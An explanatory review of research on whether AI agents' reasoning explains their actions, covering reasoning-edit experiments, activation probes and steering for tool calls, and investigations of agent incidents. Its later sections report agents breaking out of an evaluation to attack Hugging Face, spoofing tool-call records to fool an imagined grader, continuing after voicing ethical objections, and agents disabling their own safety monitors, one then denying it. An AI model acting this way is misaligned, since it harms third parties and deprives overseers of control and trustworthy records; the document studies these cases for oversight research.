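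In the maze, by contrast, a stock sentence usually changed the model's choice. Okcu and colleagues added "Looking at the grid again, the correct move here is", followed by the model's second choice. The forced choice switched every time when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time.

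The results probably differ because gpt-oss-20b had to answer immediately after the inserted sentence, while the models in the blackmail scenario could keep reasoning and override it. The maze sentence also named a specific move. If a researcher changed "Boston" to "Denver" in a model's raw reasoning just before a weather call, the call would probably be for Denver. If the edit came earlier, the model might return to "Boston" based on the user's request, so an unchanged call doesn't prove that the reasoning had no influence.

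Transplanting reasoning into another prompt can show the influence of something the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues took reasoning from a hint experiment in which a model had followed a professor's supposed opinion without mentioning it. They copied the first few sentences into a prompt without the hint, sampled 100 continuations, and repeated this with longer and longer portions of the reasoning. Across 40 questions, the hinted answer became gradually more common as they transplanted more of the text, which supports the idea that a hint influences many small choices.

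### Answers that may bypass the written steps

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) left the written reasoning in place and changed the model's internal representation of it. They ran a model on one prompt with written reasoning and one without, then copied internal values from the second run into the reasoning positions of the first. If the correct answer became less likely, the model had presumably been using what those positions contained. As a control, they did the same at randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning.

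Let $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$ be the drop in the answer's log-probability after the change to the reasoning, and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$ the drop after the control. Apart from adjustments for very small drops, the score for each layer of the model is

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}.$$

Drops of 0.6 and 0.2 would give a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means disturbing the reasoning did no more damage than disturbing other text.

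Most scores were low. On yes-or-no questions, the average score across layers ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for a small Phi model. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082 and the much larger phi-4 scored 0.0065, so training a model to reason may matter more than its size. On 20 school maths problems, scores for DialoGPT-large, an old chatbot model, ranged from 0 to 0.868.

The researchers interpret the low scores as a possible sign that models generate plausible reasoning without relying on it, but the experiments are poorly suited to showing this. For the yes-or-no questions, the "reasoning" was mostly facts and evidence supplied with the dataset, which the model hadn't written. On another test, about common misconceptions, nearly all the scores were 0, but the prompt contained only "Let's think step by step" and no steps, so there was no reasoning for the model to bypass.

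A model can also get a low score when it does use the reasoning. An early layer may copy the relevant information to other positions, and disturbing the original positions after that has no effect. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge this. Their results are a reason to test whether a model uses its reasoning, but they are little evidence of whether current agents do.

### What a developer can rerun

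A developer who has only a summary can't run these tests properly, because the model didn't generate its action from the summary. Pasting "I'll call get_weather for Boston" into the prompt and sampling 100 actions would measure how the model responds to that sentence. The model would probably call the function almost every time, even if the original reasoning later rejected the call. A thought signature doesn't help either, because the developer can't read or edit the reasoning behind it.

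With an open-weight model, anyone can stop the reasoning before a tool call and continue from there, but testing a 50-sentence text with 100 continuations per sentence takes 5,000 runs. For a hosted model with private reasoning, the provider would have to run the test.

The developer can still rerun the whole request, preferably with simulated tools so that the reruns don't make real bookings. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran each of 19 tasks ten times on each of six models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. About 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps.

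The argument score is rather harsh because it treats two ways of writing the same date as different and gives 0 whenever two runs call different tools at the same step. Differences in tool choice predicted whether a run succeeded, but differences in arguments didn't. The models are also old, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the figures may not apply to current agents.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences in every ten runs of the same question, depending on the model. Ranking models by a single run of each question gave the wrong order 29.3% of the time. A developer who compares two prompts by running each once could make the same mistake.

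Rerunning a whole request can measure how often an agent omits a required call and whether a new prompt helps, but it can't separate the effect of the reasoning from the randomness that follows it. For example, two agents might both make a required call in 90% of reruns. With the first, every piece of reasoning leads to the call 90% of the time. With the second, nine in ten pieces of reasoning always lead to the call and the tenth never does. The developer would see the same counts for both agents, but reading the reasoning from a failed run could explain only the second agent's failure.

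Comparing summaries from failed and successful reruns can help a little. If a forecast the user pasted in appears in all the summaries of failed runs and in none of the summaries of successful ones, the reasoning probably differed in a way that mattered. If the summaries look alike, the cause may have been chance, or the summariser may have left out the difference.

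## Evidence from inside the model about when it decides to act

In the maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b and forced it to choose a move. Its choice had usually stopped changing hundreds of tokens before the model stated it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also examine the numbers it computes while it processes the prompt and generates its reasoning. Several groups have used these numbers to predict tool calls, in some cases before the model has generated any reasoning.

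If a model has already decided to call `get_weather` at that point, the reasons given in its thoughts may have had nothing to do with the call. ("Decided" here means only that its computation has made one action much more likely than the others.)

### Reading a decision with a probe

Each layer of a language model outputs a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which often has several thousand entries. A single number rarely corresponds to anything as specific as "call a tool", but a weighted combination of the numbers might.

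A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a combination. Researchers record the activation at one layer and one place in the text over many runs, and label each run 1 if the model went on to call a tool and 0 if it didn't. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, the probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ contains one weight for each number in $\mathbf{x}$. The function $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the predicted probability of a call. If an activation had only two numbers, 1.5 and 1, and the weights were 2 and −1, the sum would be 2 and the prediction 0.88. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible, and researchers then test the probe on runs it hasn't seen.

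The probe is usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it gives a higher value to a randomly chosen run with a call than to a randomly chosen run without one. For example, if three runs with calls get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two runs without calls get 0.6 and 0.1, the run with a call has the higher value in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. An AUROC of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of the predictions are right, because accuracy also depends on the cutoff and how common calls are.

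A good score shows that the activation contains information about the upcoming call, but not that the model uses that information.

### Pushing the decision by steering

To test for a causal role, researchers change the activations and see whether the action changes. This is activation steering. One common method takes the average activation $\boldsymbol{\mu}_+$ over runs that ended in a call and the average $\boldsymbol{\mu}_-$ over runs that didn't, and uses the difference as a direction:

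$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation in a new run, $\mathbf{h}'$ is its replacement, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A positive $\alpha$ should induce calls and a negative one should suppress them. Setting $\alpha = 1$ would move the average activation for runs without a call to the average for runs with one.

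### Predicting calls before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used both methods on two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They tested the models on When2Call, a benchmark in which the right response may be a tool call, a direct answer, a request for missing information, or an admission that the tools can't help. They built a second test from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, by mixing simple tasks the tools could solve with requests the tools didn't fit.

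The probes could predict calls from the activation just before the first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dropped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then climbed to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' predictions before the reasoning matched their predictions at the end more than 80% of the time.

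To test whether this early signal affects the action, the researchers computed a steering vector from the activations before the reasoning. They used it to try to suppress calls in 100 examples where the model normally made one, and to induce calls in 100 where it normally didn't.

| Model and benchmark | Strengths of push | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
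| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

As a control, they pushed along an unrelated direction of similar size, taken from a task about whether statements are true or false. This changed none of the decisions, so the effect depends on the direction of the push, not just its size.

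The results for GLM on When2Call are much weaker. Suppression stayed around 10% however hard the researchers pushed, and even the strongest push induced calls in only about a fifth of the examples.

Steering worked less well when Qwen3-4B ran with its reasoning switched off. At the strongest setting on When2Call, it suppressed 18% of calls instead of 49% and induced 29% instead of 62%. Much of steering's effect therefore seems to have come from changing the reasoning. This fits poorly with the idea that the model decides first and the reasoning merely follows, since removing the reasoning should then have made little difference.

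### Steered into changing the volume

In one of the researchers' examples, a user wrote "play baby Shark" to Qwen3-4B, and the only available function was `set_volume`. The probe estimated a 0.16 probability that the model would call the function. Without steering, the model noted in its reasoning that the function couldn't play music and told the user so.

With a push of strength 12, the reasoning again described the request as being about playing music rather than adjusting the volume. It then raised the possibility that the user might want to play the song through the only available tool, and ended with the conclusion that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100". The model called `set_volume` with 100.

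Steering could also produce reasons against a call. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the probe estimated a 0.9992 probability of a call, and the unsteered model searched immediately. When the researchers steered the model against calling, its reasoning nearly tripled in length. The reasoning raised the concern that the function's example used "New York, NY" while the user had given no state, and the model asked the user for the state. A developer reading those thoughts would probably improve the description of the city field, even though the steering had caused the change.

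Esakkiraja and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort such changes into six categories. The two judges agreed on the category for 58 of the calls that steering had induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. They classed 53 as relying on invented support, such as facts or intentions the user hadn't supplied, and the other five as dismissing a constraint. But the judges' instructions identified the steered response and the direction of steering, which may have inclined them to find rationalisation.

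The researchers conclude that reasoning often rationalises a decision that the model has already encoded. The steering results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the steering continued during the reasoning. The researchers computed the steering vector from a point before the reasoning, but added it while the model processed the prompt and throughout generation. Qwen3-4B was therefore being steered towards calling a tool while it generated each sentence about the song. That steering could have produced the argument for changing the volume, so the argument doesn't show that unsteered reasoning works the same way.

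The pushes may also have been very large. If the researchers used the vector as their formula gives it, a strength of 12 moves the activations by twelve times the distance between their averages with and without a call. Few normal activations would lie that far out. The researchers may have scaled the vector down first, since they attribute the higher strengths for GLM on BFCL to its larger activations, but the formula doesn't include that step. A better test would apply one small push at the last token of the prompt and none during the reasoning.

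Even under this pressure, the thoughts in the volume example predicted the call exactly, although they explained it poorly.

### An early tendency and a settled decision

The early probe results don't depend on steering, but they don't fully support the claim that the model decides before it reasons. The early reading matched the final one in just over 80% of cases. Some of the mismatches are probably probe errors, and in others the reasoning may have changed the outcome.

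In the umbrella example, a probe might well predict a tool call from the question alone, before the reasoning considers the pasted forecast. A probe applied that early could be right about most weather questions and still be wrong about those where the reasoning changed the decision.

Cues in the prompt may also explain some of the probe's accuracy. Some When2Call examples have an empty tool list, so a classifier that only checked for an empty list would get most of those right. In the BFCL test, examples that needed a call came from different parts of the benchmark than those that didn't, and a probe might have learned to tell the parts apart. Researchers can test for this by training another classifier on the words of the prompt alone and seeing how much better the probe does. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such comparison.

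Mendi and Bent (2026) made this comparison for a different kind of action in *Why2Speak*. Their assistant follows a group conversation and has to decide whether to speak now, for example to correct a mistake, or stay silent. They ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning enabled and probed it at several points.

| What the classifier reads | AUROC for speaking or staying silent |
|---|---|
| The words of the conversation only | 0.631 |
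| Activation before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activation 25%, 50% or 75% through the reasoning | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activation at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

For at least three quarters of the reasoning, the probe did barely better than a classifier based only on which words appeared in the conversation. Mendi and Bent also probed a version that answers without reasoning. At the end of the prompt, that probe had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a classifier using only the words.

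The two high scores are less informative than the low ones. The version without reasoning, which the researchers apparently fine-tuned to output the decision directly, generates its decision as the next token, so its activation at that point must contain the decision in some form. At the end of the reasoning, the text may already include a sentence such as "I should stay silent", and Mendi and Bent warn that the probe may just be detecting what the model has written.

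The low scores are harder to dismiss, but they don't prove that the decision forms late. The tests at different points in the reasoning used only 196 examples, built from short extracts. Complete conversations did show a modest early signal beyond what the text alone could predict. A linear probe can also miss a decision that the model represents in a more complicated way.

They also altered the reasoning to test its influence on decisions. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions, and replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference suggests that the content of the first half had some effect, though much of the change came from disrupting the usual format.

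### Easy questions and hard ones

Task difficulty could explain why one study found an early signal and the other didn't. Deciding whether a volume control can play a song takes little work, but knowing when to interrupt a conversation seems much harder for Qwen3-8B, which missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard tasks directly, using multiple-choice questions instead of tool calls. They ran DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. At each stage of the reasoning, a probe predicted the model's final answer from its activations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged from the text alone whether the model had indicated an answer yet.

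On MMLU, the probe could predict the answer accurately from the start, long before the text indicated one. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the text-based method both began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference in how fast the two methods' accuracy improved during the reasoning, with 0 meaning they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the benchmarks was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227.

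Reasoning is "performative" when it continues as if the question were open although the model is already confident of its answer. Asked about the meaning of "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. Before it wrote any of this, a probe had already assigned more than 90% probability to its eventual answer.

An early answer isn't always final, however. On a question about Python code, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% as the reasoning followed the rules of Python 2. The 38th step corrected this to Python 3, the version specified in the question, and the probe's prediction changed too. Sudden realisations, backtracking and reconsiderations like this were about half as common in responses where the probe's confidence was high throughout, at 0.020 per step compared with 0.045. So phrases like "wait, that's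 wrong" in the raw reasoning seem to indicate something about the model's uncertainty, although the researchers found no consistent link between their exact timing and shifts in the probe's output.

The dip that Esakkiraja and colleagues found early in the reasoning could have occurred because the decision became harder for the probe to detect, even if the model stayed just as committed to it. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes performed near chance, because the activation at an arbitrary token rarely contains the answer. They had to use an attention probe, which learns which earlier tokens to draw on. Just before generation, every run is at the same point in the prompt's format, but five per cent of the way into the reasoning, one run may be in the middle of a function's name and another at a comma.

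If the pattern carries over to tool calls, thoughts before a routine call to `get_weather` will often be performative in Boppana and colleagues' sense.

### A tendency to call that the request suppresses

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, traced the decision to call a tool through a model's layers in much more detail. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off, so that the first token it generated either opened a tool call or began an ordinary reply. They gave it a `write_file` tool and pairs of requests that differed in one word. The model called the tool when given "Write the function body in solve.py" and replied in text when given "Discuss the function body in solve.py".

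They computed the average difference in layer 24 activations at the last token of the prompt across 300 such pairs. Adding this vector once, at its natural size, to 200 new "discuss" requests made all of them produce a call. Subtracting it from the "write" requests removed every call.

This is a much cleaner intervention than a strong push throughout the reasoning. The perfect scores are partly due to selection, because the researchers kept only pairs in which changing the verb had changed the response. In simulated customer-service conversations with long histories and many tools, removing the vector suppressed 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it induced calls in 70.0% of turns that would otherwise have been text. Random vectors of the same size changed at most 1.5%.

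The tendency to call a tool came mainly from the part of the prompt that shows the format of a tool call. When the researchers removed that part, the probability of a call dropped almost to zero. The verb "write" did not create the tendency, since the average probability was already 85% with a neutral verb such as "handle". It fell to 0.4% with verbs like "discuss", which activated components inside the model that suppressed the call. Switching off the five strongest of these, out of 655,360, brought calls back in 25.5% of the requests without any change to the wording.

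This model was set up to call a tool, and certain requests suppressed the call. The effect also depended on which tools were available. "Review" led to a call 4% of the time with `write_file` and 100% of the time with `submit_review`.

In Gong and colleagues' layer-by-layer measurements, a probe could tell the two kinds of request apart at layer 1, with an AUROC above 0.9, but the state that controlled the call formed only in layers 20 to 23. The layer 1 probe was detecting the wording of the request. Because the wording varied with the outcome in every pair, the probe would have appeared to predict the call.

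### When a plan has no call

None of this directly explains why a model would write "I'll call get_weather for Boston" and then stop. But a model could state a plan without making the call if the internal signal that makes it likely to write about a call is partly different from the one that makes it likely to start a call.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Two Llama models then almost stopped calling tools, and accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the 8B model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the 70B model. The researchers write that the model "narrates its intent to call tools but never produces a valid invocation".

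A linear probe on the prompt could still predict which tasks these models needed a tool for, with an AUROC of about 0.93 for both. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the models encode the need for a tool but can't express it. Yet text that announces a tool call does express the need, and only the call is missing. The probe predicted whether the model would fail the task without a tool, not whether it would call one. And "never produces a valid invocation" may include attempts in the wrong format, which would be a different fault from making no attempt.

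In a more relevant experiment, they started the models' responses with either "I need to use a tool for this question" or a sentence saying that no tool was necessary, depending on the probe's choice. The Llama models partly ignored these sentences, but followed the probe's choice when the researchers instead inserted the beginning of a tool call or a direct answer. The beginning of a call evidently influenced these models' tool use more than a sentence about calling a tool did. Current reasoning models have had far more training in turning reasoning into calls, so they may not behave this way.

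Cheng and colleagues looked for separate signals in the experiment where models had a calculator or a search engine. They trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call it. They then compared the probes' weights, $\mathbf{w}_c$ for need and $\mathbf{w}_a$ for the call, with the cosine similarity

$$\cos(\mathbf{w}_c, \mathbf{w}_a) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_c \cdot \mathbf{w}_a}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_c \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{w}_a \rVert},$$

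which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. At the last token and last layer of Llama-3.1-70B, it was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on factual questions. The activations contained both kinds of information, but in almost unrelated directions.

Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models in the study, called the calculator for 26% of the arithmetic problems where it needed it and 14% of those where it didn't. When need and calls are so loosely related, probes for the two will tend to point in different directions, so the difference between them is less surprising than it sounds. Cheng and colleagues showed that pushing along the call direction changes calls, but they didn't test whether pushing along the need direction does too. Without that test, their results can't show that the need signal doesn't affect calls.

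They also ran a version in which each model first wrote "yes" or "no" to whether it needed a tool and then did the task. The models' actions contradicted their answers in 2% to 20% of arithmetic problems and 0% to 36% of factual questions, depending on the model. The model at 0% had answered "no" to every question and called no tools. Models usually did what they had written, but some often didn't.

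The idea that partly separate signals drive the stated plan and the call is therefore a hypothesis. None of these researchers tested it by examining activations in turns where the model stated a plan but made no call. There is also evidence that the plan and the call are closely connected, including the reasoning swaps in the file-system experiment and a result from *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, replacing a driving model's reasoning with a wrong version cut its navigation score from 72% to 12%.

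The same failure could occur by chance, without a separate signal, if the software picked an unlikely token after the reasoning. Runs with the same reasoning would have identical activations up to that point, so no probe of those activations could predict which runs would end in a call.

With an open-weight model, researchers could check this without a probe. Cheng and colleagues use a simple measure,

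$$P(\text{call}) = \frac{p_{\text{tool}}}{p_{\text{tool}} + p_{\text{other}}},$$

where $p_{\text{tool}}$ is the probability of the token that opens a tool call and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the probability of the likeliest alternative. Researchers could collect turns in which the raw reasoning ends with a clear plan to call a tool and no call follows, and compute this value at the point where the call should have begun. A value of 0.9 would suggest an unlucky token. A value of 0.02 would mean that the model was very unlikely to make the call despite having just written that it would.

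They could then add a tool-call vector at that point in the turns with low values. If the model called `get_weather` for Boston, the plan would have been intact and the model would have lacked only the tendency to open a call. If it called a different function or left the arguments empty, the sentence in the thoughts would have reflected less of a plan than it seemed to.

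## Investigations of misbehaving agents that used their reasoning records

The experiments with edited reasoning and activations need a model that researchers can run again. Investigators of a real incident start with a record of what an agent did, and they may not have the model. After its agents hacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack. Outside investigators could read what the agents had written, but they couldn't delete a sentence and rerun the model to see whether the attack would still have happened.

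### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent breaks into a program through a specified flaw and retrieves a secret string called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found each other on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

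OpenAI published its technical report alongside a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had reviewed the raw reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of training and evaluation runs. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

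The agents' persistence is hard to explain without their reasoning. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without breaking into anything. According to METR, they could have got a perfect score by submitting these flags, but they instead carried on for days and attacked Hugging Face.

The reasoning and messages show that the agents acted this way because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so nobody could have inferred this false belief from its rules.

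The agents' behaviour also fits the belief. They warned newcomers not to look at the flags for the newcomers' own tasks, because they thought seeing a flag would disqualify the agent assigned to that task. Some agents that had already seen their own flags volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their attempts, reasoning that they had little left to lose.

It is less clear what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. METR had an AI reviewer tag the motives that 100 agents expressed as they joined the attack. It found an interest in the scoring program in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89, so at least 86 expressed both. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring program. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on agents trying to find or steal solutions. The agents' reasoning could support either account, and METR didn't have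 time to check the tags carefully.

An agent's expressed motive may also have had little effect on its actions, as in the blackmail experiments, and nobody could test this on the deactivated model.

Some of the best evidence about what caused the behaviour comes from outside the reasoning records. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This strongly suggests that impossible or very hard tasks led agents to look for other ways to pass. OpenAI also found that probing of off-limits infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. How the behaviour arose in training was outside METR's remit, so that part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's account.

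### Doubts and promises in the raw reasoning

An agent's reasoning can change how an investigator interprets its actions. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software package using an interface that let it compare its version with a hidden original. It found a way to copy the original and got a high reward. In its reasoning, the agent had written "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." It had apparently noticed a possible problem and gone ahead anyway. Without that record, the copying might have passed for a clever use of the interface, and OpenAI says it sometimes wants agents to find shortcuts.

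Raw reasoning can also show options that an agent considered and dropped. METR's AI reviewers searched every transcript for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking. They found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." Their actions alone would not distinguish these agents from the hundreds that never considered it. The agents' stated reasons for staying silent deserve some scepticism, since METR notes that agents that saw no way to report the problem didn't look for one.

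Objections in an agent's reasoning poorly predicted what it would do next. OpenAI quotes an agent that wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." It paused, but continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents called the attack unethical, wrote "We won't", and did withdraw. METR found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what the agents did. A developer who read a summary of the first agent's objection would probably have expected it to stop.

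Even with the raw reasoning, METR's investigators did not know whether one agent kept its promise. The agent, which called itself KAM1196A, had agreed to an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task. It hesitated, weighed the benefit to the other agents, and wrote "We'll honor." METR says the agent appears to have decided to go through with the experiment, but a footnote adds that the AI reviewer's analysis didn't make clear whether it did. The investigators had left OpenAI's offices by the time they added the story to their report.

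An agent may also fail to carry out a plan because its run was cut off. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an external process probably killed them. If one of them had just written that it would submit its answer, the missing submission would look like an omission in the transcript, even though the agent never had a chance to act.

### Missing and falsified records

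For its first two visits, METR relied on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for each one's author. The agent found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more. METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. "Well over" slightly overstates the result, because with one message unexplained in a sample this small, agents outside the set could still account for nearly 5% of the activity.

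Many of the transcripts were also missing parts, so METR estimates that it could see only a bit over 90% of the activity. Some parts were lost when an agent's computing environment reset, which also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it could see messages it didn't remember sending, so if asked, it could have falsely denied sending them without lying.

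In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the agents spoofed tool calls, so the transcripts didn't match what had happened. They did this in preparation for fooling the grader they imagined.

When a developer's program records its own calls, that log is usually a better guide to what the model did than the model's account. Here the agents had tampered with the record of calls, and their reasoning helped expose the tampering. After one test, an agent noted excitedly that the spoof had worked. All the spoofing METR found was small and obvious, but METR can't rule out subtler cases.

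OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but METR reports altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, so its report doesn't address the discrepancy.

METR searched for attempts by the agents to manipulate their reasoning and found none, though one agent wondered whether anyone logged its thoughts. METR suggests that the agents may have been less concerned about graders reading their chain of thought because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If so, the reasoning may have been informative partly because the agents didn't expect it to count against them, and agents that did expect this might write less candidly.

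### AI reviewers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators couldn't read them all. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected extracts and many messages themselves, but much of what they learned came from AI summaries of the raw reasoning.

These summaries had serious faults. One reviewer invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and another missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph. Reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it a harmless diagnostic. The first reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents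 on the message board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, powering about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in its analysis but isn't confident it would have detected any.

The reviewers' mistakes matter most for claims that something was rare or absent. An early search for deception missed all the spoofed tool calls, and a later one missed some that METR already knew about. Both METR and OpenAI report little evidence that agents tried to deceive humans, as opposed to automated checks. They may well be right, but their findings aren't fully independent because they draw on many of the same records. METR's AI reviewers also tended toward charitable interpretations.

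METR says that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, though the work would have been impossible in the time available. Readers of its report have even less direct access to the evidence, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 extracts of raw reasoning and METR paraphrased the others. The report marks passages whose meaning METR wasn't sure of. In one, METR couldn't tell, even from the original, whether an agent planned to interfere with its own submission or with the scorer's commands.

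### Monitoring before and after the attack

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) explains that GPT-5.4 Thinking reads an agent's reasoning and tool use to find conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules. People review the suspicious cases. Flagged behaviour includes attempts to get around security controls, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026).

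An agent's reasoning could help a reviewer judge cases like these. Suppose an agent can't download a file and tries another source. If it wrote "The setup guide lists a mirror, so I'll use that", the second attempt is probably an ordinary workaround. If it wrote "The policy blocks this file, so I'll look for a copy elsewhere", the same action looks much worse. Both quotes are invented, and an innocent one wouldn't prove that the agent was unaware of the policy.

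*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* puts the volume at tens of millions of interactions, so even a tiny rate of false alarms would send the human reviewers many innocent cases. The article calls the system real-time, but IT Brief UK says it reviews sessions after they end, in which case it could help explain an incident but not stop it.

OpenAI's monitors didn't run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the current system differs from the one OpenAI had in July. During the investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, catching the same incident is a fairly easy test.

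An alert also helps only if people act on it. On June 27, OpenAI's security tools detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes another problem from the company's internal use of AI. A model designed for long tasks had failed in ways that the company's existing tests didn't cover. OpenAI paused access, then added a monitor that looks at whole trajectories and gave users more visibility and control. Reading whole trajectories should help with plans like KAM1196A's, where the promise and the action may be far apart.

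### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases, disclosed by OpenAI in October 2026, in which agents interfered with safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol turned off a testing system's security alerts while repairing the system. Its instructions had told it not to post in the workplace chat app. On October 6, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra copied some code from a different project and disabled its own monitor in the process. It then denied this to the programmer.

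Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, notes that these tasks were routine. OpenAI said it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation and hadn't determined whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

Even very clear reasoning might not show whether the agent was overzealous or evading monitoring. Suppose the first agent had written, "The user said no chat messages, and these alerts send them, so I'll turn them off." That would fit an overzealous reading of the instruction. But the hint experiments show that a model can give a sensible argument for an action while leaving out something that influenced it, so an agent inclined to evade monitoring might write the same sentence.

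OpenAI could run a better test by giving many copies of the agent the same instruction, with security alerts in half the runs and harmless progress notices in the other half. If the agents switched off both equally often, the instruction would probably be to blame. If they switched off the security alerts much more often, that would suggest a problem specific to monitoring.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the second agent's denial. The changed code is enough to show that the denial was false. Whether it was a lie depends on what information the agent had when it answered. The agent might have copied code that lacked the monitor without detecting that it was missing.

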